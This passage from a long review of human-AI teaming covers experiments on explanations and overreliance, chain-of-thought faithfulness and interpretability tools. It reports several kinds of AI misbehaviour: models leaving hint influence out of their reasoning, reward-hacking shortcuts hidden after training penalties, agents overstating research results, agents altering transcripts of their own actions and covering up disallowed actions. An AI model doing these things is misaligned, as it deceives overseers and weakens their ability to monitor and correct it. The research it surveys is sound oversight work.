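An explanation that persuades the person to accept all of the machine's advice leaves the team at 80. Someone who had been ignoring the machine would improve from 70 to 80 without getting any better at telling when it is wrong. But someone who could already spot half of its mistakes would drop from 85.5 to 80. A rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show that an explanation has improved anyone's judgement. An experiment has to count separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

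### Explanations that persuade

Many early studies reported that explanations made teams more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow its advice more often would have raised their scores. They ran experiments with 1,626 people in which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test.

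Every group with an AI saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time, and explanations brought no significant benefit in the other two tasks either.

Although this average was flat, explaining the AI's preferred answer in the beer and logic tasks made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In the book review task, however, people did about 5% better with the explanation than without it when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes were obvious to a human reader.

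The two kinds of task used very different explanations. For reviews, software highlighted the words that seemed to have influenced the AI most, a rough causal explanation. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote short arguments for the answers, based partly on a test preparation book, and these arguments had nothing to do with why the AI had chosen those answers. Both kinds of explanation persuaded people, so an explanation can increase reliance on a machine without describing its actual reasoning.

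Explanations can also fail to persuade people who should trust a machine more. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites work in which some people hesitated to accept predictions from a model that was far more accurate than people, even when the model explained its predictions.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference.

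People's skill at the task did matter. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule a machine. If so, how well people use an explanation may depend more on what they already know than on how good the explanation is.

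### When do people check?

People who don't examine an explanation can't use it to spot a mistake. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making people think before they accepted advice. They showed participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. It suggested replacements and explained them by flavour and carbohydrate content. Some participants saw the AI's suggestions and explanations immediately. Others had to click to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first. The table shows how often the 199 participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

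| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Made to click, wait or choose first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice with an explanation did far worse than people who got no advice. Making people think first recovered part of this loss but didn't improve their overall score, which implies that they also rejected more good advice. Participants who trusted the AI more, or liked their version of the system more, tended to do worse when it was wrong. The experiment can't show what the explanations contributed, because no group saw the AI's advice without an explanation.

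The strongest case for explanations starts from the effort it takes to use them. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose, perhaps unconsciously, between accepting an answer, checking it and doing the task themselves. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the answer take much less effort than doing the task. In many earlier experiments, explanations didn't do this. For example, to check an explanation of an answer about a passage, you have to read the passage, and by then you could have answered the question yourself.

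Researchers used mazes with four possible exits to test whether explanations stop people from accepting an AI's wrong answers. The AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. It reduced this overreliance in the largest mazes, which are slow to solve even though a highlighted path through them is still fairly quick to follow. A written version of the same path ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw this version.

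Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a right answer paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent. If checking raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to nearly 100%, it is worth about 10 cents at the higher rate but only a fifth of a cent at the lower. Experiments with very small payments may therefore exaggerate how carelessly soldiers or pilots would accept advice, though soldiers and pilots often have less time to check.

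The maze result supports causal explanations less than it supports explanations in general. The highlighted path works as a proof because anyone can follow it and see whether it reaches the exit, however the AI found it. A truthful account of the software's search might have been useless for checking the path. A causal explanation helps with checking when it names a fact that the person can look up. If the supply robot sends a photograph of the depth marker at the ford, a soldier can check in seconds that the water is at 60 cm. That depth justifies the detour, but the photograph doesn't prove that the robot took the detour because of the depth, and the robot's actual reason matters for predicting what it will do at the next ford.

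### Language models as advisers

A language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, which makes persuasion easier. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues found in a large 2025 experiment that explanations increased people's reliance on a language model's right and wrong answers alike. People relied less on wrong answers when there were links to sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. Both results fit the argument about checking, since a reader can open a source or notice a contradiction without solving the problem.

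In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars each judged the prices of 16 cars, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations therefore made people more accurate overall, but there was no sign that they helped people spot the AI's mistakes.

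Even the best group was right only 66.9% of the time, so participants in every group would have done better on average by accepting all the advice. About two-thirds of the machine's answers that they rejected were right. Their larger problem was disuse, or relying on the machine too little, and persuading them to accept more of its advice partly corrected this.

The AI also made separate assessments from each car's photographs and its specifications, and some participants could see both. When the two agreed, seeing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but reduced rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they disagreed, seeing them changed nothing. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate either way, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Outside an experiment it often does, so relying on agreement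 can be reasonable. It becomes risky when both assessments come from the same model, as they did here, and can share the same error. An operator who is told that a drone's camera and radar agree should ask whether the same program interpreted both.

One proposed remedy is to have the machine give arguments against its own answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems that most of them could not solve, taken from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from a language model, half of which were wrong.

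| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

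In Palod and colleagues' study, the difference in the last column, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, grew with every kind of explanation. The model's written reasoning did as well as the arguments for and against an answer. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments really helped people tell right from wrong answers. People shown those arguments did accept the fewest wrong answers, but each group had only 25 people, who made about 100 judgements of wrong answers between them, so the seven-point gap from the group without explanations could easily be chance. Bansal's team had tried something similar by also explaining the second-best answer when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but the accuracy of the human-AI team didn't improve.

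Participants found the one-sided arguments the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, in 83% of responses, compared with 56.5% for the written reasoning, even though a different model had written those arguments afterwards. This suggests that people's sense of understanding a machine is a poor guide to whether they do.

The broadest recent evidence is slightly more favourable to explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. As in 2024, people with an AI outperformed people alone but did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. This time, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. The comparison is exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways. When the AI is better than the person,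 explanations would also produce this gain if they simply persuaded people to follow the AI more often.

### Confidence figures and track records

A machine can also help people decide when to rely on it by telling them how likely it is to be right. Take the machine that is right in 80 of 100 cases, and suppose it reports 90% confidence in 60 of them and 65% in the other 40. If these figures are accurate, it gets 54 of the first group right and 26 of the second. A person who is right 70% of the time should accept the first group and decide the second alone, which gives

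54 + (40 × 0.7) = 82

This is less than the 85.5 that a good explanation could achieve, but the person only has to compare two numbers. In Lee and See's terms, the overall figure of 80% helps with calibration, and a separate figure for each case adds resolution. The rule assumes that the person is as accurate on cases that are hard for the machine as on the others. If the person gets only 60% of those hard cases right, the total is 78, and accepting everything would have been better.

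The evidence on confidence figures is mixed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which showing a model's uncertainty helped people recognise unreliable advice and reduced overreliance. But Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and others in which confidence figures made people's trust better calibrated without making their decisions more accurate. People couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones that had the same confidence, and a figure of 65% doesn't help them do so.

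Warnings have had similar results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a test of three measures with 400 people, including a permanent disclaimer and highlighting of words for which a language model had low confidence. Each measure reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally didn't make people better at choosing when to rely on the model.

Confidence figures also have to be accurate. Bansal's team had to correct their AI's confidence using extra data before showing it to anyone, and Palod and colleagues cite evidence that the figures language models produce when prompted are often too high. Even so, a plain figure is quicker to read than an explanation, and in Bansal's experiments adding an explanation had no measurable benefit. Designers who want people to rely on a machine appropriately should probably start with accurate confidence figures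 and add explanations where people can easily check them.

Lee and See recommend showing people how a machine's past performance varied with the situation, which is more informative than a single average. But a track record covers only the conditions in which someone has used the machine, and an update can suddenly make it obsolete. A robot that has judged depth correctly at 95 of 100 fords in daylight has no record for its first night crossing. A soldier who knows that the robot relies on an ordinary camera has a reason to check the water before that crossing.

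## Can a language model's account of its own actions be believed?

An engineer who built the supply robot can vouch that it judges depth with an ordinary camera. A language model on the robot might give a soldier the same explanation only because most robots have cameras. A convincing explanation from the model is therefore little evidence that the stated reason was the real one.

An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the behaviour. It can be plausible without being faithful, as when a drone turns back because of a threat but its explanation cites the battery.

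### Testing an explanation

Researchers can test faithfulness by changing one factor in the input. If the answer changes, the explanation should mention that factor.

Suppose a language model plans convoy routes, and in 100 test cases it correctly recommends the main road. Researchers rerun each case with one added sentence: "The colonel thinks the east road is best." The model now recommends the east road in 40 cases. Its explanation mentions the colonel in 10 of them and cites only fog, distance or fuel in the other 30. The model's score is

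10 / 40 = 25%

The 60 cases in which the recommendation stayed the same don't count, because it isn't unfaithful to leave out something that made no difference.

*CRoS* (2026) scores models this way, using hints that point to wrong answers on questions the model otherwise gets right. It also uses open-ended questions, so the model is less likely to reach the hinted answer by chance. Since a model's answers vary from one run to the next, some of the 40 switches might have happened without the colonel's opinion. Running each case many times with and without the hint would show how many.

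### Hints that models don't mention

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a suggested answer in the prompt could change a language model's answer without being mentioned in the reasoning the model wrote out before answering. In 2025, a team at Anthropic reported the same problem in models trained to reason at length.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reproduced the result with three small models. One of their hints was "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning left the hint out at least 80% of the time, and almost always when the hint was in the formatting of the question.

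Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models, most of them much larger, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Their reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials, ranging from 2% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, excluding one model with very few trials. The 20.7% figure includes trials in which the hint had no effect, so it doesn't measure faithfulness the way the convoy example does. Models most often followed hints about what a user believed, which matters for teams because teammates will often tell a machine their opinions.

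When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. This doesn't follow, because the hint was still in the conversation, where a model could find it when asked. Instructing models to report hints raised the reporting rate to 100%, but 68.2% of responses to questions without hints also counted as reporting one. Some of these false reports may be an artefact of the scoring, which searched for words such as "hint" and so could have counted "I see no hints" as a report.

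### Is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. No short explanation can list everything that influenced an answer, so a model may leave out the professor because it leaves out a lot. If so, it should mention the professor in some of its attempts. With 16 attempts per question, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts barely increased the chance of mentioning hints in the formatting.

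At least one mention in 16 attempts is a low bar. If a model mentions the professor 13% of the time on every question, the chance of at least one mention is

1 − 0.87^16 ≈ 0.89

A teammate normally gets one explanation, not 16, and would hear about the professor 13% of the time.

Their other evidence is stronger. They replaced the written reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, the reasoning had contributed to the answer. In many settings, the answer changed in over 20% of the cases that had failed the hint test, and in one setting it changed in 60%. They also found that a hint can affect the answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint. For example, the colonel's opinion might lead the convoy planner to emphasize the fog on the main road, which might then change its recommendation.

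In that case the fog really is a cause, so the explanation is true but incomplete. Leaving out the colonel's opinion can still mislead a teammate who needs to predict the planner as badly as a false explanation would. An operator who hears only about the fog will wrongly expect the same recommendation on a foggy day when the colonel has no opinion.

Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which such reasoning tended to be faithful, and evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A planner that has to work through 20 road closures in writing will probably reveal more about how it chose its route than one that can pick a route immediately.

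Reading a model's written reasoning may become a weaker check as models improve. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

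### Penalties that teach silence

Training can also make written reasoning less honest. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

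Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggested shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

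If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less often. The model needn't have intended to hide anything, because training favours whatever escapes the penalty.

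Google and Anthropic have both made this mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the incidents at Anthropic and warns that later models could inherit the problem if their training starts with the affected reasoning. A team that wants honest explanations from a machine has to be careful about penalizing what those explanations reveal.

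### Reports of finished work

An agent's account of what it did is usually easier to check than its account of why, because actions leave traces. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI had two models try to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results. A manager who relied on the write-ups would have had to rerun the methods to discover this.

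Agents may also tamper with the traces themselves. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the evaluation group METR found that agents involved in a security breach had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts of their own actions that it evaluated. Lindsey also mentions AI systems trying to cover up disallowed actions. After-action reviews like the one in Minecraft depend on accurate logs, so the agent under review shouldn't be able to edit them.

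### Can explanations predict what a model will do?

The argument for Lawless's claim is that teammates need causal explanations to predict each other. Researchers can directly test whether an explanation helps a teammate predict a model's answers, without knowing the true cause of any answer.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected their answers and explanations. Other language models then predicted how each model would answer a slightly different question, perhaps about an older patient. They did this with and without the explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

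gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%.

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains from 11% to 36.5%. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. That is useful, but most wrong predictions stayed wrong. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

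Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle can't have been the whole reason for the first choice, and anyone who relied on it to predict the second would have been wrong.

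The models' own explanations also predicted their behaviour better than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign of self-knowledge, but it could also happen without a model examining its own workings. A model that gives a lot of weight to age when it diagnoses heart disease may also tend to mention age when it writes about heart disease. A teammate benefits either way, but explanations that only reflect what the model tends to write about could fail when a cause is something it wouldn't normally mention.

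These experiments have not shown how well people would make the same predictions. The predictors were language models, which can read every explanation carefully, and the questions had only two possible answers.

### Running the experiment instead of asking

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that looks for odd behaviour in language models and finds the cause by editing the prompt. In one case, a model had to explain a program containing this function:

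randomNum(max, min) = a random whole number from 0 to max − 1, plus min

The model gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the function gives numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, it made the mistake once in 30 attempts, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

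Each investigation takes 5 to 15 such edits and costs about $1 to $2. For an agent that works on software, this is often a better way to find out why it did something than asking it. The method works less well for a drone in a valley, because nobody can reproduce that afternoon's wind and light.

Karvonen and colleagues also used the results to train models to predict how an edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved considerably, even on kinds of prompts that were not in their training. This is more encouraging than an earlier method they cite, which gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on more general questions. *CRoS* reports that another kind of training makes reasoning more faithful. However, results were mixed when Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. A yes-or-no question such as "would you still turn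 back without the rain?" may therefore get a more reliable answer than "why did you turn back?", but the person has to think to ask about the rain.

### Can models observe themselves?

Neither training nor accurate prediction shows that a model can observe its internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an October 2025 paper listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, reports evidence that it sometimes can. Researchers inserted the internal activity for a concept into a model and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model identified the concept in about one in five trials. There are too many possible concepts for luck to explain that rate, but it is still far too low for a teammate to rely on.

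Later work suggests why a model's self-knowledge might be patchy. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, Anthropic found that models have a small set of concepts that they can put into words and use in some of their step-by-step reasoning, while other processing is more automatic. If that is right, a model could correctly report that it had considered the fog and still have no access to the process that made it favour the colonel's road.

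### Translating internal activity into text

Another approach bypasses the model's own account. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate a model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, into ordinary English. Their tool has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model:

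1. The verbalizer turns the numbers into a description.
2. The reconstructor tries to recover the numbers from the description alone.

Training rewards the two parts when the recovered numbers are close to the originals. The numbers are harder to recover from a description that leaves out important information, so descriptions should become more informative. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that both parts are first trained on Claude-written summaries of the preceding text, because training was unstable without this step.

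When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool's descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was in a test but hadn't said so. A team could use such a tool to check whether a machine had detected something that it left out of its report. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this use more generally, for example by checking whether the descriptions reveal an essay writer's native language when the model can't or won't state it. The tool may also keep working after small updates to a model, since Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that people can reuse it on lightly retrained versions.

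The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so the two parts could develop a private code in which, for example, "the sky is green" stands for a low battery. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that this happened consistently in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the truth. The descriptions contained false wording that the reconstruction depended on. A translator released for a real model seemed to work by conveying the gist instead. This is more reassuring, but a description with the right gist can still have wrong details.

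Even accurate descriptions of a model's internal activity may leave out causes. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools for reading this activity, including this one, and asked it to predict whether an edit would change a model's behaviour, without letting it make the edit and rerun the model. None of the tools improved its predictions. The descriptions almost always mentioned both the factor being edited and the behaviour, but when the factor did affect the behaviour, they included the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

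The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests in which researchers trained a model to hide something. They may be better at finding information a model holds than at explaining its behaviour. Lindsey's team runs monitors based on such tools in Anthropic's products, but says the monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### How imperfect can an explanation be?

Lawless asks teammates to explain themselves "however imperfectly", and it would be unfair to hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often can't say what influenced them. In one of their studies, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason,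 and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied it.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases report a plausible cause, much as an outside observer would. The models tested by Mayne and colleagues did fairly well by that standard, since their explanations were more useful than an outsider's, although the tasks were too different for a real comparison. Human teams manage to work together despite such errors, so occasional false explanations are not enough on their own to disqualify a machine from a team.

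The kind of error matters more than the number of errors. In the earlier example, the drone has returned early, and the probability that it met a threat is 0.36. The onboard language model now reports that there was no threat.

| How the language model produces its reports | How often it is right | Probability of a threat after it reports none |
|---|---|---|
| From the drone's records, with few errors | 90% | 0.06 |
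| From the drone's records, with many errors | 64% | 0.24 |
| By always giving the likelier answer, "no threat" | 64% | 0.36 |

(In the first two rows, errors are equally likely whether or not there was a threat.)

The second and third models are right equally often, but only the second gives the operator new information. The third has no access to what triggered the return, so it reports what is usually true, which the operator already knew. Its reports may sound better than the second model's because they are always plausible. The phrase "however imperfectly" can reasonably cover the second model, but not the third.

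Errors are even worse when they cluster in one kind of case. Suppose an agent explains 95 of 100 actions correctly, and the other five are the ones in which it broke a rule. Its explanations would be 95% accurate overall but useless for finding out when it breaks rules. The Google run suggests that training can push errors into exactly those cases. A team can check for this by rerunning a sample of past decisions without the cause the agent gave, including some in which it had a reason to break a rule. If the agent still does the same thing, its explanation was at best incomplete.

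## What does the machine need to learn from the person?

Engineers can't rerun a person's decision to find out what caused it, as they can with a machine's. If a machine needs the reason for an operator's order, the operator has to explain it or the machine has to infer it. William Lawless claims that people and machines must explain themselves to each other, but most experiments on explanation have tested only machines explaining themselves to people.

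### A model of the teammate

A soldier radios the supply robot, "Bring the water to the bridge." To do this well, the robot needs to know what the water is for, because drinking water is more urgent than water for washing. It also needs to know whether the soldier has heard that the bridge is down, where the squad is going next, whether the soldier is free to listen to a reply, and how much the squad can carry. The robot can't get this information about the soldier's goal, knowledge, plan, attention and limits from the order alone.

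Klein, Woods and others covered part of this in their 2004 challenges, which require a machine to model its teammates' intentions and interpret their signals. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, thought machines would struggle because they lacked a "theory of mind", the ability to work out what someone else is thinking. A person asked to put down a glass of water looks for a table, but a robot that knew only the literal meaning of the request might drop the glass.

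Charles Billings and David Woods, who both studied cockpit automation, expected this asymmetry between people and machines to persist. If they are right, people will always do most of the coordination.

Language models have narrowed the gap. A current model doesn't need to be told that the glass belongs on a table. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) gave programming agents a vague first request, and some of the best agents' plans covered more than 80% of the full set of goals, though the model that graded the plans may have scored them too high. *SWE-Together* (2026), which rebuilt 109 tasks from real coding sessions, found that stronger agents generally succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections.

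It is less clear what a machine should do with its model of a person. The National Academies ask whether the machine should adapt to the individual, to anyone in that role or to people in general, and how the person will understand the resulting changes in its behaviour. For example, if the supply robot classifies a soldier as tired and sends shorter messages, the soldier may conclude that there is little to report.

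### Why give a machine a reason?

Barnes and colleagues describe an agent that sends a ground robot to watch a bridge. The robot falls behind schedule just as the task becomes more urgent. The operator can tell the agent to send an aircraft instead, which solves this one problem, or tell it that speed now matters more, which should also improve its later choices.

A reason also helps a machine work out when an order no longer applies. Say an operator tells a drone to stay out of the north valley. The drone knows about a rescue helicopter flying there, a storm, and residents' complaints about noise. Only one of these prompted the order, and the drone considers each equally likely to be the reason. The table shows what the drone would gain if the operator added "because of the helicopter".

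| What changes | Order without a reason | Order with the reason |
|---|---|---|
| The helicopter lands for the day | 2/3 chance that the order still applies | The order no longer applies |
| The storm passes | 2/3 chance that the order still applies | The order still applies |
| The helicopter moves to the south valley | 1/3 chance that the drone should now avoid the south valley | The drone should now avoid the south valley |

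The last row is the most dangerous, because the drone could obey the bare order exactly and still fly into the helicopter's path.

However, knowing the reason for an order shouldn't let the machine cancel it on its own. The operator may have had a second reason and mentioned only the first, or the drone may have confused the helicopter with another one. It is safer for the drone to report that the helicopter seems to have landed and ask whether it may enter. The drone can ask this specific question only because it knows the reason for the order.

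### When the driver sees what the car can't

Before overtaking, the automated car that Walch and colleagues tested needs its driver to tell it one fact, whether the road ahead is clear. In the early trials, no traffic was coming when the car asked. In the final trial, the researchers added an oncoming car about 246 metres away without warning the drivers. At the speeds involved, the oncoming car would have passed in about five seconds.

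Only eight of the 32 drivers waited for it. Four approved too early but cancelled in time, and in the other 20 cases the automated car had to abort the manoeuvre. The design was partly to blame, because the car followed only 18 metres behind the slower vehicle, which blocked the driver's view as well as the sensors'.

Some drivers may also have relied on the car to catch their mistakes. One said she had tried approving and then cancelling to find out whether anything was coming. The car, however, treated her approval as confirmation that the road was clear. Walch and colleagues suggest tracking drivers' eyes, so that the car can decline an approval from someone who hasn't checked the traffic.

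### Who should speak first?

In the overtaking study, the car requested what it needed, but people are less reliable about asking machines. In *Towards Human–Robot Teaming* (Chiou, Demir and colleagues, 2021), participants worked with a robot searching a collapsed building in Minecraft. They watched its video and marked victims and structural changes on an old floor plan. A researcher secretly played the robot, which explained its departures from the plan automatically, only on request, or never.

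In pilot tests, most people didn't ask for anything, so the researchers added a fourth group that received some training in asking the robot questions. The training led to more communication than automatic explanations did, but it didn't improve performance or shared awareness. Teams did best when the robot volunteered information and gave a moderate amount of explanation. Chiou and colleagues point out that a person who has to ask for information must work out what is missing, phrase a request and send it before doing what anyone receiving information must do, which is watch for it and take it in.

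In *Exploration of the Impact of Interpersonal Communication and Coordination Dynamics*, Demir, Cohen and colleagues report a second analysis of the 60 participants. They found that teams that kept returning to the same communication patterns performed better but had no better shared awareness. More flexible teams adapted better to changes in the building.

These results suggest that a machine should volunteer information, which requires some idea of what the person doesn't know. The evidence is only indirect, because the robot followed a script and the researchers measured shared awareness by the accuracy of the participant's map. The experiment didn't test what a robot could learn from its teammate.

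### Agents that depend on their users

Recent benchmarks do test this, usually with a language model playing the user. They compare agents that have everything they need from the start with agents that depend on the user for part of it.

In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) asked agents to fix customers' phone problems. The agent controlled the company's systems, but only the customer could change settings on the phone, so the agent had to guide them. In a comparison condition, the agent controlled both the systems and the phone. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed essential facts from tasks, such as how short a "quick" pit stop is, and let the agent ask for them. Raghavendra and colleagues had the user reveal requirements gradually.

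*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave web agents the same tasks as worded by 44 invented people, who might leave out requirements or add their own. *RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 101 command-line tasks with a scripted user who supplied information, corrected the agent and changed requirements.

| Benchmark | Agent | Has everything at the start | Depends on the user |
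|---|---|---|---|
| Barres and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 52% | 34% |
| Trinh and colleagues, database tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| Li, Cao and colleagues | Average of nine models | 68.9% | 44.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | Average of 11 models | 47.4% | 46.8% |

The first result is old, and newer models may lose less on those tasks. But Li, Cao and colleagues included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in their tests, and every model lost between 28% and 45% of its original score.

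Part of the loss comes from the tests themselves. Li, Cao and colleagues scored agents against the original request, and in 11.2% of the cases that lost points, the agent had stopped because the user wanted it to. In the tests by Raghavendra and colleagues, the simulated user sometimes left out a necessary requirement, and these omissions made up about 12% of the causes of failure they identified.

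Liu and colleagues found almost no average loss from adding a user. With a user, 17.9% of runs changed from failure to success and 18.5% from success to failure. They conclude that the effect depends on how a model handles feedback, but agents' results vary from run to run, so many of these changes might have happened without a user.

In their more detailed results, agents passed 98.8% of tests in which the user changed requirements one after another, but only 54.4% of tests that required keeping to earlier constraints and 29.3% of tests with conflicting instructions. In about half of the cases where the finished work broke an earlier constraint and the agent's communication was checked, the agent had passed every communication check. A user in that position has good evidence that the agent understood, and may not discover the problem until much later.

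Users also communicate by changing the work directly. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated user edit the agent's code halfway through a task in a way that conflicted with the goal. Success rates fell by 7.7 percentage points on average, and agents kept the conflicting code in 63.3% of failed runs. The drop was only 1.8 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.3 for GPT 5.5, so the strongest models are already fairly good at coping with a teammate's mistakes, at least in code they can test.

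Real people may also not bother to give their reasons, and a machine can't learn them otherwise. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 40 people solved puzzles with GPT-4.1, where one partner saw the target pattern and the other had the pieces. The human-AI pairs didn't get significantly better over four puzzles, whereas human pairs usually do. The paper also cites a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding if they thought their partner was an AI.

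### When should an agent ask?

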